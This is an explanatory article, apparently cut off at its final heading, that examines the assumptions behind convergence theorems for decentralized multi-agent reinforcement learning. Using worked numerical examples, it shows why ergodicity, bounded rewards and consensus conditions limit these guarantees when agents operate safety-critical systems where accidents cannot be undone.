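# Standard assumptions in decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning theory and their limits for safe multi-agent systems

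## What does a convergence theorem for decentralized multi-agent learning promise?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in a shared environment. In the decentralized kind, no central controller gathers all the agents' rewards or chooses all their actions. Researchers study it for robot teams, power grids, sensor networks and road traffic, where a central controller may not exist or may cost too much to install.

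Much of the theory consists of convergence theorems. Each guarantees that, under certain assumptions, a particular learning algorithm converges to a point with a particular property. Anyone who wants to put a team of learning agents in charge of vehicles or a power grid can rely on such a theorem only if the task satisfies its assumptions and the guaranteed property is one the application needs.

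### One agent

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning is a search for a good policy.

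The literature measures how good a policy is in two main ways. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the discounted return, J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], which is the expected sum of rewards with a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the long-run average, which is the expected total reward over T steps divided by T, as T grows without limit. This average gives near and distant rewards equal weight, but a one-time reward or penalty has no effect on it.

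The long-run average return is an awkward score if it depends on where the agent starts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the chain of states is ergodic under every policy, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. In the long run, an ergodic chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state, wherever it starts. These shares are its stationary distribution, and the average return is the average of the states' rewards weighted by them.

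Many of the algorithms with convergence theorems are actor-critic methods. The critic estimates the value of an action, meaning how well things will go if the agent takes that action and then follows its current policy. The actor is the policy itself, which has adjustable parameters. Suppose the critic's estimate for the present situation is 5, the agent collects a reward 1 above its average, and it lands in a situation that the critic puts at 6. The new reward and estimate add up to 7, so the critic raises its original estimate part of the way from 5 to 7. The actor then shifts its parameters so that actions with higher estimated value become more probable. If the critic is accurate, this shift follows, on average, the gradient of the return, which is the direction of steepest improvement. Proofs usually make the actor's steps shrink faster than the critic's, so that the policy hardly changes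 while the critic's estimates adjust to it.

### Several agents

Zhang, Yang and colleagues extend the model to N agents. At each step every agent picks an action, and the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and each agent's reward. The agents may have different reward functions, and each observes only its own rewards, but the goal is to maximise the average reward across the team. For example, a warehouse robot might receive rewards only for its own deliveries, while the operator cares about the whole fleet's deliveries. Given the state, the agents choose their actions independently, so their joint policy is a product policy.

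The single-agent method is hard to apply here because improving the team's return requires a critic for the team's average reward, and each agent never observes most of the rewards in that average. Several methods work around this.

Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes centralized training with decentralized execution as the most common arrangement. During a separate training phase, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the true state, the other agents' policies, and all the rewards. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato covers the simpler case in which all agents share a single reward.

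Independent learners have no centralized training phase. Each runs an ordinary single-agent method as if it were alone, which requires little and is easy to program. But the other agents are part of each learner's environment and keep changing as they learn, so that environment no longer has the fixed transition rule of a Markov decision process.

Networked agents also learn without a central controller, but they exchange messages with each other. Their communication graph has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that can exchange messages. In the algorithm of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, each agent updates its critic using its own reward and sends the critic's parameters to its neighbours. It then takes a consensus step, replacing its parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs. Repeated averaging spreads the effect of every reward through the network, although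 no agent transmits its reward. Most of the theorems discussed below concern networked agents.

Papers use the word "network" in different ways, though. In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the graph also describes which agents physically influence which others, and there is no consensus step. Each agent uses information from agents at most k links away.

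### Safety as a budget

Most of this literature defines "safe" using the constrained Markov decision process. The environment returns costs as well as rewards, for instance one unit of cost for each near-collision. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the expected cumulative cost of each kind within its budget. Individual runs can still exceed a budget, because the limit applies to the expected total. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with constraints that must hold at every step, which are stricter and harder to learn under.

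With several agents the costs can belong to the team or to its members. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) has one cost function for which all agents share responsibility, and one budget per episode. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent private costs and private limits, all of which depend on everyone's actions. In their experiment five agents each try to reach their own landmark without collisions, and the constraints concern the distance between agents. (They write a constraint as a floor under a quantity such as distance. A change of sign turns that into a ceiling on a cost.)

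The standard way to handle a budget is to put a price on breaking it. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The learner then maximises

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

where C(π) is the expected cost of the policy and d is the budget; with several budgets there is one such term for each. For a fixed price this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward for an action is its original reward minus λ times its cost. The price then responds to the result. If the budget is 5, the current policy runs up 8, and the step size is 0.1, the price rises by 0.3. If the policy spends less than the budget the price falls, though never below zero. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the prices.

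### What the conclusion can be

Theorems about these algorithms differ both in when they place convergence and in what the algorithm converges to.

The weaker kind of guarantee about timing is almost-sure convergence, which means that, with probability one, the parameters approach a limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. The 2018 theorem of Zhang, Yang and colleagues is of this kind, so it gives no number of steps after which training could stop.

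A finite-time rate bounds the error after a given amount of training. Lu, Zhang and colleagues measure the error by a gap with three parts: how far the policy is from a point where its gradient is zero, how badly the Lagrange multipliers fit the constraint violations, and how much the agents' copies of the parameters disagree. They prove that the expected square of this gap shrinks at a rate of log(N)/√N over N iterations, provided each update averages over enough simulated runs. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the gap takes about sixteen times as many iterations. The rate is useful for comparing algorithms but less useful for deciding when a particular team is ready, because it contains constants that few people could compute for a real task.

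It also matters for safety which policy the bound covers. The bound of Lu, Zhang and colleagues applies to an iterate picked at random from the whole run. Many guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture of all the policies produced during training, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out for the single-agent case in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. A mixture can meet a cost limit even when some of its policies exceed it. Suppose a machine can run fast, with reward 1 and cost 1, or slow, with reward 0 and cost 0, and its average cost must not exceed 0.5. The best policy runs fast half the time. But a primal-dual learner maximizes reward minus a multiplier times cost, so running fast is always better when the multiplier is below 1, and running slow is always better when it is above 1. The learner can therefore swing between the two extremes as the multiplier moves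 around 1. The average cost over training is then about 0.5, but the final policy may have a cost of 1, twice the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues show an established primal-dual method oscillating on a similar two-action problem, and they prove guarantees for the final policy of a modified method.

Convergence theorems usually guarantee that the algorithm converges to a first-order stationary point, where no small change of the parameters improves the objective to first order. Lu, Zhang and colleagues aim for stationary points in the constrained problem because, they note, finding the global optimum is NP-hard in general.

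A stationary point can earn half the optimal reward, as in an example from Zhang, Shi and colleagues with two agents, a single state and two actions, a and b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two agents choose a. The expected reward is 2pq + (1−p)(1−q), and its slope in p is 3q − 1. So if the second agent chooses a less than a third of the time, the first does better by choosing a less often, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Two agents who both start below one third drive each other to (b, b) and stay there, earning 1 instead of 2. This happens even though the agents have the same interests, they see the full state, and the chain is ergodic. A central controller that chose the joint action would not get stuck, because its objective is linear in the probabilities of the four joint actions.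 The agents get stuck because they use a product policy, so moving from (b, b) to (a, a) requires both to change at once, while each agent's gradient reflects only the effect of changing alone.

At (b, b), neither agent can gain by switching on its own. Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that even this weaker property can fail at a stationary point when the agents see only part of the state.

Some theorems do guarantee convergence to a global optimum, but with drawbacks. Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove one by adding an entropy bonus to the objective, which rewards agents for keeping their policies random. If the bonus is strong enough to remove the traps, the algorithm converges to the optimum of the altered objective. In the two-agent game, a short calculation shows that any bonus weight above 3/4 leaves a single optimum. With a weight of 1, each agent at that optimum chooses action a about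 80% of the time, and the team's average reward is about 1.33. That is better than the trap, but the agents now mismatch in roughly three rounds out of ten, which would be unacceptable if a mismatch meant a collision. Zhang, Shi and colleagues present the bonus as a remedy but don't claim that it works in every case.

### When an assumption fails

The assumptions of a convergence theorem are together sufficient for its conclusion. If any of them fails, the theorem does not establish whether the algorithm converges, and the algorithm may still work well.

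Some assumptions mainly make the proof easier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues assume that the algorithm keeps pulling the policy parameters back into a bounded region, and they remark that this step is "merely for analysis purposes" and may be unnecessary in experiments. Other assumptions become unnecessary when someone finds a better proof. Earlier guarantees for the final policy in constrained problems often required every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, which for a vehicle would include states in the middle of a crash. Lu, Lin and colleagues prove their result without this assumption.

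The two-agent game proves that gradient learning with product policies can end at a suboptimal point, so no proof can guarantee that it reaches the optimum in general. This counterexample is stronger evidence than a missing assumption, which would show only that an existing proof does not apply.

When a real task breaks an assumption, the guarantee can be affected in three ways. The proof may no longer work, leaving no guarantee. The guarantee may still hold, but with a larger error. Or the error may be so large that the guarantee is useless, even though it is still true.

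One quantity in the analysis of Zhang, Shi and colleagues can produce all of these. Agents more than k links away usually have some effect on an agent, so ignoring them can cause errors. To bound this effect, the analysis adds up the largest change that each neighbour's state, and the agent's own state and action, can cause in the probabilities of the agent's next state. Let ρ be the largest such sum over all agents. If ρ is below 1, a result borrowed from Qu and colleagues shows that everything beyond k links can shift the agent's values by at most r·ρ^(k+1)/(1−ρ), where r is the largest possible reward.

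With ρ = 0.5 and k = 3, the bound is an eighth of r. The agent's values are slightly off, and the theorem carries an extra error term that an engineer can compare with the margin the task allows. With ρ = 0.99 and k = 3, the bound is about 96 times r, only slightly below the 99 times r at k = 0. The theorem still applies, but its guarantee is too weak to be reassuring. Once ρ reaches 1, the formula gives no bound. The influence of distant agents may still fade, since the condition is only sufficient, but someone would have to show this for the system in question by other means.

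## Which assumptions do the standard theorems make, and what does each do in the proof?

The 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues on networked agents is the usual starting point for this theory. Grosnit, Cai and Wynter (2021), in *Decentralized Deterministic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with the first decentralized multi-agent actor-critic algorithm with a convergence guarantee, and they build their theorems on it. Most later results reuse its assumptions, some in stronger form and some in weaker form.

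### The algorithm

In Algorithm 1 of the 2018 paper, each agent i stores a running average mᵢ of its own reward, the parameters ωᵢ of its critic, and the parameters θᵢ of its policy. The critic Q(s, a; ωᵢ) estimates how much the team's reward will exceed its long-run average if the agents take joint action a in state s. At each step, the agents take a in s, receive their rewards rᵢ, arrive in state s′ and choose their next joint action a′. All agents see s, a, s′ and a′.

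Each agent first corrects its critic:

δᵢ = rᵢ − mᵢ + Q(s′, a′; ωᵢ) − Q(s, a; ωᵢ)

ω̃ᵢ = ωᵢ + β δᵢ ∇Q(s, a; ωᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the new estimate and the old one (7 − 5 = 2 in the earlier example), and β is the critic's step size. The agent also moves its running average toward the new reward by replacing mᵢ with (1 − β)mᵢ + βrᵢ.

It then changes its policy:

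Aᵢ = Q(s, a; ωᵢ) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ; ωᵢ)

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α Aᵢ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)

The sum runs over the agent's own possible actions b and holds the other agents' actions, a₋ᵢ, fixed. So Aᵢ compares the value of the agent's action with the average value under its policy. If its critic assigns a value of 6 to driving on and 4 to waiting, and its policy chooses each with probability 1/2, driving on has an advantage of 1 and becomes more probable. The policy's step size is α.

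Finally the agent sends ω̃ᵢ to its neighbours and takes the consensus step:

ωᵢ ← Σⱼ c(i, j) ω̃ⱼ

The number c(i, j) is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's parameters, and the weight matrix C collects all of them.

The policy update is local because the agents use a product policy. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and agent i's parameters θᵢ appear in only one term, so the agent can compute its own part of the team's gradient without knowing the other agents' policies. It still needs to see everyone's actions, because the team's Q-function depends on all of them.

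Zhang and colleagues give a second algorithm, in which the critic estimates only the value of each state. The agents then also have to learn and share an estimate of the team's average reward for each state and joint action. Its convergence theorems need almost the same assumptions.

### The list of assumptions

Global observability and the product policy are part of the model. The two theorems about Algorithm 1 add the following assumptions, numbered as in the paper.

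- 2.2: Every agent gives every action a positive probability in every state, and these probabilities vary smoothly with θ. The chain of states is ergodic under every policy that the parameters can express. Zhang and colleagues call this standard in earlier work on actor-critic methods.
- 4.1: After each update the agent projects θᵢ back onto a compact (closed and bounded) set, which is large enough to contain a local optimum. They describe the projection as a common way to stabilise such algorithms.
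- 4.2: A fixed bound covers every reward at every time. They call this "rather mild" and say that practical models with finitely many states and actions readily satisfy it.
- 4.3: The weight matrix meets four conditions. (a.1) Each agent's weights add up to one, the weights that others put on any given agent add up to one on average, and no positive weight is smaller than some constant η. (a.2) Agents put weight only on neighbours and on themselves. (a.3) The consensus step shrinks disagreement on average, which formally means that the matrix E[Cᵀ(I − 11ᵀ/N)C] has norm below one. (a.4) Given the past, the weights are independent of the rewards the agents are about to receive.
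- 4.4: The critic is linear, Q(s, a; ω) = ωᵀφ(s, a), where φ is a list of bounded features. No feature is a combination of the others, and no combination of them is constant.
- 4.5: The step sizes β and α each have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum. The ratio α/β goes to zero, and the ratio of successive values of β goes to one.

With finitely many states and actions, the *expected* rewards take only finitely many values, so they are bounded. But the rewards themselves are random and their noise could still be unbounded, so finiteness alone does not justify assuming bounded rewards. The assumption also puts no limit on how large the bound may be, which matters when designers use large penalties to discourage accidents.

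The defence of linear critics is that temporal-difference learning with nonlinear functions can diverge. Zhang and colleagues knew of no actor-critic method with a convergence guarantee for nonlinear critics, even for a single agent.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.6 is about the critics. It needs assumptions 2.2 and 4.2 to 4.5, and it keeps the joint policy fixed. With probability one, the average of the agents' mᵢ then converges to the team's long-run average reward J(θ), and every agent's ωᵢ converges to the same vector ω_θ, the only solution of

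Φᵀ D (R̄ − J(θ)·1 + PΦω − Φω) = 0.

The matrix Φ has a row of features for each pair of a state and a joint action. D is a diagonal matrix with the long-run frequency of each pair, R̄ lists the team's average rewards, and P contains the transition probabilities between pairs. The expression in brackets is the expected temporal-difference error for each pair. Some error may remain at the solution, but changing the feature weights could not correct it. A single learner that saw all the rewards would reach the same ω_θ.

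Theorem 4.7 is about the policies and needs the whole list. With probability one, each θᵢ converges to a point in the set of asymptotically stable equilibria of

dθᵢ/dt = Γ̂ᵢ( E[Aᵢ ∇ log πᵢ] ).

These are the resting points to which the equation's solutions return after a small disturbance. The expectation uses long-run frequencies and the limiting critic ω_θ. Γ̂ᵢ removes any part of the movement that would leave the compact set.

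The expected update in this equation generally differs from the gradient of the team's reward. Zhang and colleagues give the difference:

E[Aᵢ ∇ log πᵢ] = ∇J(θ) + E[(Q̂ − Q) ∇ log πᵢ],

where ∇J(θ) is the gradient in θᵢ, Q̂ is the limiting critic and Q is the true value. They conclude that the limit lies in a small neighbourhood of a local optimum provided the critic's error is small.

A critic error that depends only on the state and the other agents' actions cancels in the last term, by the same identity that lets the agent subtract an average when it computes Aᵢ, but an error in comparing the agent's own actions does not. Suppose that in one state braking is truly worth 1.0 and driving on 0.8, but the features can't distinguish this state from safer ones, so the critic puts braking at 0.85 and driving on at 0.95. Each value is off by only 0.15, yet the expected update favours driving on,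 and if the error persists, the agent will learn to drive on. "Small" therefore has to mean small compared with the difference in value between the actions. Where two actions differ little in average reward but a lot in risk, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will learn the safer one.

The projection also prevents the policy from becoming deterministic, even in the limit. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, θ is the log-odds of the first, and the projection keeps θ between −5 and 5. Then the less likely action always has a probability of at least 0.67%. With ten such agents, at least one takes its less likely action in about 6.5% of steps or more, however long they train.

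### Why the critics come to agree

The proof starts with the critics. Because α/β goes to zero, Zhang and colleagues can treat the policy parameters θ as constant while they study the critic parameters ω. The ratio can take a long time to become small. Their simulations with linear critics use β = 1/t^0.65 and α = 1/t^0.85, which satisfy assumption 4.5, but after a million steps the policy's step size is still about a sixteenth of the critic's.

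The next step in the proof is to show that the critics' parameters stay bounded. When the parameters become large, the proof rescales them. At that scale the bounded rewards have little effect, and the rest of the update pulls the parameters back. This step, too, relies on the minimum weight η, which ensures that the product of many successive weight matrices has a limit.

With the parameters bounded, the proof splits the agents' estimates into their average and each agent's deviation from it. Condition a.3 makes the deviations shrink. For example, suppose three robots stand in a line, only neighbours can communicate, and the robots use the Metropolis weights that Zhang and colleagues suggest. Two neighbours then put weight 1/(1 + d) on each other's estimates, where d is the larger of their numbers of neighbours, and each robot puts the remaining weight on its own. Here every link has weight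 1/3. If the robots' estimates of some parameter are 3, 6 and 12, one consensus step turns them into 4, 7 and 10. The average stays at 7, and the sum of squared deviations falls from 42 to 18. For this line, each step reduces the sum to at most 4/9 of its previous value.

Meanwhile, each agent's own rewards keep pushing its critic away from the others. Each push is proportional to β, and bounded rewards and features limit its size. Because successive values of β are nearly equal, the shrinking keeps up with the pushes, and the typical disagreement becomes proportional to β. The disagreement therefore goes to zero as β does.

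This part of the proof gives a convergence rate, although the theorem states only a limit. With β = 1/t^0.65, on runs where the parameters stay within a given bound, the typical disagreement after t steps is at most a constant divided by t^0.65. The constant depends on that bound, so it can't be known in advance.

Where the proof uses the bound on rewards, it mostly needs only a bound on their expected squares, so some unbounded rewards might be acceptable. The proof also needs a stricter communication condition than the one stated. Condition a.3 averages over all the randomness in the weights, but the proof applies it given everything that has happened so far, so the same shrinking must take place whatever state the agents have reached. Zhang and colleagues remark that link failures are usually independent of the past. The averaged condition would then be enough, but this independence doesn't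 hold for robots that lose contact when they drive apart.

### Why they agree on the team's value

The column condition in a.1 prevents the critics from agreeing on the wrong estimate. Suppose the first of two agents averages both agents' estimates equally and the second ignores its messages. Each agent's weights add up to one and disagreement still shrinks, so a.3 holds. But the weights on the first agent's estimate add up to 0.5 and those on the second's to 1.5, which violates the column condition. Both critics end up estimating the second agent's rewards alone. If the first agent suffers all the collisions, neither policy will learn to avoid them, even though the algorithm has converged.

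Many consensus algorithms require the columns of the weight matrix to add up to one at every step. Zhang and colleagues require this only on average, which allows schemes such as broadcast gossip, where one agent at a time sends its estimate and its neighbours move toward it. Assumption a.4 matters for these schemes because it makes the weights independent of the rewards. Without it, an agent could broadcast less often just after a penalty. The others' messages would then dilute its correction before it could spread, and the team would underestimate the penalty.

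Given these conditions, the average of the critics follows the same update, up to noise, as a single critic that learns from the team's average reward. This step requires global observability, which lets all agents multiply their errors by the same feature vector φ(s, a), so that the average of their updates equals the update for the average reward. If each agent used features of its own partial view, neighbours would be averaging parameters that have different meanings.

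The proof must still show that this average critic has exactly one equilibrium. Ergodicity ensures that the transition matrix P has a single eigenvalue equal to one, which belongs to the constant function, and that all its other eigenvalues have real parts below one. The update therefore shrinks every error toward zero except a constant shift of all the values. The last part of assumption 4.4 rules out this shift by ensuring that the features can't express it. The other part, that no feature is a combination of the others, ensures that different parameters give different values. Because action probabilities are positive, every action in every state occurs in the long run and so contributes to the solution.

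In their simulation with 20 agents, 20 states and two actions per agent, Zhang and colleagues ensured ergodicity by adding 0.00001 to every entry of the random transition matrix. A physical task cannot be adjusted this way, and an irreversible accident breaks the assumption. The simulation's linear critics also leave out a lot, since each one describes about 21 million pairs of a state and a joint action with 10 random features. The decentralized algorithms still reached about the same average reward as centralized versions with the same kind of critic. This supports the claim about consensus, but it does not show that either version came close to the best possible reward.

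### Why the policies settle

After showing that the critics converge for each fixed policy, the proof considers how the policies change. Each update of the policy parameters θ is the expected update plus noise and an error caused by the critic's slight lag. This error vanishes because the critic learns on a faster time scale. The noise has a finite total effect because the squares of the step sizes α have a finite sum and all the quantities involved are bounded. The sum of α is infinite, so the step sizes don't limit how far the policy can move.

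The policy therefore follows the differential equation in Theorem 4.7 more and more closely. To prove that it converges, Zhang and colleagues use the standard Kushner–Clark lemma, which requires the expected update to be a continuous function of θ. The long-run frequencies and the limiting critic must therefore vary continuously with the policy. They do if every policy has a unique stationary distribution and gives every action positive probability, as assumption 2.2 requires. The projection keeps θ in a compact set, where ∇ log π stays bounded.

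### Deterministic policies

Grosnit and colleagues replace random policies with deterministic ones and finite action sets with continuous ones, such as steering angles. They argue that most real control tasks need a deterministic policy. They no longer need the positive-probability condition, but they do need several others. The number of states must still be finite. Rewards and transition probabilities must be bounded and change smoothly with the action, with bounded first and second derivatives. The chain must be ergodic under every deterministic policy, even though there are no random actions to help connect the states. The weights must be independent of the current state and actions as well as of the rewards.

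The on-policy algorithm, in which agents learn from the actions their current policies choose, also requires the sizes of all changes in the step size α to add up to a finite total. Any steadily decreasing α satisfies this, so the condition adds no restriction in practice.

The on-policy result has the same form as Theorem 4.7, and the limit is near a local optimum if the critic's slope with respect to the action is accurate. This accuracy is hard to achieve because a deterministic policy tries only one action in each state, so the data contain no information about how the value would change if the action were slightly different. The slope has to come from the features. Grosnit and colleagues had an extreme case of this problem in their experiment, where ten agents choose vectors that should add up to a target. The task has no state, so the pure on-policy method would have learned nothing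 useful from its critic, and they therefore added random noise to the actions.

That experiment also breaks two of their assumptions, but the agents still learned to coordinate. The cost is quadratic and therefore unbounded, and the critic includes a constant feature.

The off-policy algorithm lets agents explore with one policy while they learn another. The guarantee then covers a different objective, the immediate reward of the learned policy averaged over the states that the *exploring* policy visits. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra 1 now and leads to a state where the team loses 100. The objective counts the 100 only as often as the exploring policy visits that state, whether or not the learned policy takes the shortcut, so the shortcut looks like a pure gain. This is a serious weakness for safety, because the theorem can hold exactly even when the agents learn actions that cause harm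 one step later. Each agent must also know at every step what the others' learned policies *would* do, even though the others are following their exploring policies.

### A global optimum in finite time

Koppel, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Average-Reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Randomized Linear Programming*, observe that most guarantees for decentralized learning had been asymptotic or had covered only part of the problem, such as evaluating a fixed policy. The finite-time analysis of distributed temporal-difference learning by Doan, Maguluri and Romberg (2019) covers only evaluation. An operator can use such a bound to estimate how soon the agents will be able to judge a given policy, but not how good a policy they will find.

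Koppel and colleagues bound the time needed to reach a nearly optimal policy. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a table of the share of time the team spends in each state taking each joint action. The average reward and the constraints on a valid table are both linear in the table's entries, so finding the best policy is a linear program, in which any local optimum is also a global one. Every agent keeps its own copy of the table and of a list of state values, averages both with its neighbours' copies, and improves them with a primal-dual method.

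This approach needs stronger assumptions about the environment. The agents must have a simulator that generates samples of states, actions and rewards, and the rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Under every policy, the chain must have a mixing time of at most t_mix, meaning that from any starting state its distribution comes within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the stationary distribution in at most that many steps. Also under every policy, the long-run share of time in each state must lie between 1/(√τ·|S|) and √τ/|S|, where |S| is the number of states and τ is a constant above 1. The proof uses t_mix to limit the size of the state values, and τ to keep the sum of the table's entries for each state from getting too close to zero. The algorithm takes both t_mix and τ as inputs, so they must be known before the agents start learning.

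An asymptotic theorem that assumes ergodicity does not account for how fast the system mixes, which affects how many samples learning needs. For example, a two-state system that switches states with probability q at each step is ergodic for any q strictly between 0 and 1. Theorem 4.6 therefore applies equally to q = 0.1 and q = 0.001, although the mixing times are 4 and 347 steps. The bound of Koppel and colleagues grows with (1 + 4t_mix)², so by that bound the slower system needs about 6,700 times as many samples.

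The condition on τ is even harder to reconcile with safety. With 100 states and τ = 4, the team spends at least 0.5% of its time in every state under any policy, including the dangerous states. If a good policy can reduce its share of time in a dangerous state to one in a million, τ has to be at least 100 million, and the number of samples grows with τ².

The communication conditions also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. The weights in each row and each column must sum to one at every step, and for some fixed number B, the links that appear in any B successive steps must connect the whole team. Neither version implies the other. If three robots in a line use their two links alternately on a fixed schedule, B = 2 works, but a.3 fails because one robot is cut off at every step. If each link instead works with probability one half at each step, a.3 holds, but no B works because an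 outage longer than B steps will eventually occur.

Under these assumptions Theorem 2 of Koppel and colleagues guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose average reward is within ε of the optimum. The number of samples has the order of

τ² (1 + 4t_mix)² · √n · E₀ · |S||A| · D · log(1/δ) / ε².

Here n is the number of agents, |A| is the number of joint actions, and E₀ measures how far the first guess is from the optimum. D accounts for communication between agents. For small η/n², it is close to 8n²B/η, where η is again the smallest positive weight. With ten agents and η = 0.1, D is about 8,000 if the graph is connected at every step (B = 1) and about 80,000 if connecting everyone takes ten steps (B = 10). A single run of the method succeeds with probability 2/3. To reach 99%, the agents run it five times, test the results and keep the best.

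The larger obstacle is |A|, the number of joint actions, which multiplies with every new agent. The experiments used two agents on a 3 × 3 grid, with 81 joint states and 16 joint actions, and three agents on a 2 × 2 grid. The runs lasted ten million steps. In both settings the agents matched the centralized solution, while independent learners did much worse.

Gradient learning got stuck at half the best reward in the two-agent game, but this theorem can guarantee a global optimum because every agent works with the table of joint actions. The agents can therefore move from (b, b) to (a, a) directly, as a central controller could. They must still act separately, so Koppel and colleagues have each agent extract its own policy by summing the joint policy over the others' actions. This step can reduce the reward. Suppose that (a, a) and (b, b) both gave a reward of 2 and a mismatch gave 0. A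 joint policy that plays each pair half the time is optimal, with an expected reward of 2. Each agent's extracted policy would choose a or b with equal probability, and the agents' independent choices would match only half the time, so the expected reward would fall to 1. No reward is lost if the joint policy settles on a single joint action in each state, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. The policy it covers is an average over the whole of training, which makes such mixtures more likely.

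All the theorems in the table assume that every agent observes the full state and the joint action, and that the Markov chain is ergodic under every policy the agents might use.

| Theorem | Further conditions on the environment | Rewards | Communication | Values and policies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 4.6 | Finite states and actions | Bounded | Rows sum to one, columns on average; disagreement shrinks on average at each step | Linear critic; fixed policy with every action possible | All critics converge to the same estimate of the team's value; no rate |
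| Zhang and colleagues, 4.7 | Finite states and actions | Bounded | As for 4.6 | Linear critic; smooth policies with every action possible; projection | Policies converge to a stable equilibrium, near a local optimum if the critic's error is small; no rate |
| Grosnit and colleagues, on-policy | Finite states, continuous actions, smooth transitions | Bounded and smooth in the action | As for 4.6, with weights also independent of state and actions | Linear critic; smooth deterministic policies; projection | As for 4.7, if the critic's slope in the action is accurate; no rate |
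| Grosnit and colleagues, off-policy | Finite states, continuous actions, smooth transitions | Bounded and smooth in the action | As for on-policy, plus the actions that others' learned policies would take | Linear estimate of the reward; smooth deterministic policies; projection | Stable equilibrium for immediate reward in the states that the exploring policy visits; no rate |
| Koppel and colleagues, 2 | Finite states and actions, known mixing time, near-uniform stationary distribution, simulator | Between 0 and 1 | Rows and columns sum to one at every step; connected within every B steps | Full tables for states and joint actions | Joint policy within ε of the global optimum with probability 1 − δ, after a bounded number of samples |

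## What happens when an accident cannot be undone?

All these theorems assume ergodicity, which requires that the team can get from a state with a wrecked vehicle back to one where the vehicle works. The assumption is false if the team can enter a state it can never leave. It is also false if one robot out of ten can break for good, because even if the other nine carry on, the team can never return to a state with ten working robots.

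The agents can't restore the assumption by learning to avoid the accident, because Zhang and colleagues also require every policy to give every action a positive probability. If some action can wreck a vehicle, every policy will sometimes choose it. In the earlier example, the projection kept the probability of an agent's less likely action at or above 0.67%. If that action wrecks the vehicle in a certain state, even an agent that has learned to choose it as rarely as the projection allows has about a one-half chance of crashing within 100 visits to that state.

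Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complain in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Their definition is weaker than that of Zhang and colleagues because it only requires that *some* policy lead from any state to any other. A robot helicopter that can't recover on its own after a crash doesn't meet even this weaker condition.

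### Weaker conditions on the environment

A Markov chain with finitely many states always ends up in a closed set of states, which it never leaves and within which it can get from any state to any other. A unichain has only one such set, though it may pass through other states before entering it. In an ergodic chain, the closed set contains every state. If a team is certain to crash eventually, its chain is therefore a unichain whose closed set is the crash state alone.

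*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a unichain that doesn't cycle, the average reward over a single run and the expected reward at the current step converge to the same number as the run gets longer. This still holds for a team that is certain to crash, because both converge to the reward in the crash state. But they converge to that same reward under every policy that eventually crashes, so the result gives no reason to choose one of these policies over another.

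Zhang and colleagues' theorem about critics does not apply when a crash is permanent. The equation for the limiting critic weights each state by its long-run frequency, which is then zero for every state except the crash state. The equation therefore does not determine the values of the states in which the team still works, which are the values the agents need.

Other conditions concern what some policy *can* do. A decision process is communicating, as Moldovan and Abbeel define it, if for any two states some policy leads from one to the other. A weakly communicating process may also contain states that the team leaves for good under every policy, such as a start-up phase. Wan (2024), in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, proves almost-sure convergence under this condition for a form of Q-learning, a method that learns the value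 of each action under the best policy. The earlier proof by Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar required unichains. The extension is useful for a fleet that could park forever at either of two depots. A policy that keeps the fleet at whichever depot it reaches has two closed sets, so the unichain condition fails, but under other policies the fleet can drive from one depot to the other.

The extension doesn't help with permanent crashes. No policy leads out of a crash state, so it can't communicate with any other state. The weakly communicating condition can then hold only if every policy eventually leaves all the other states for good, which means the team crashes whatever it does.

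A better proof could not remove this limit. According to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022), weakly communicating MDPs are the most general class in which a learner with a single stream of experience can be sure to find a policy with the best average reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the reason in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". In the starting state, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't tell which is which without trying one, and then it can't go back. Any method for learning where accidents are irreversible must therefore rely on something besides the learner's own experience.

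### A breakdown in numbers

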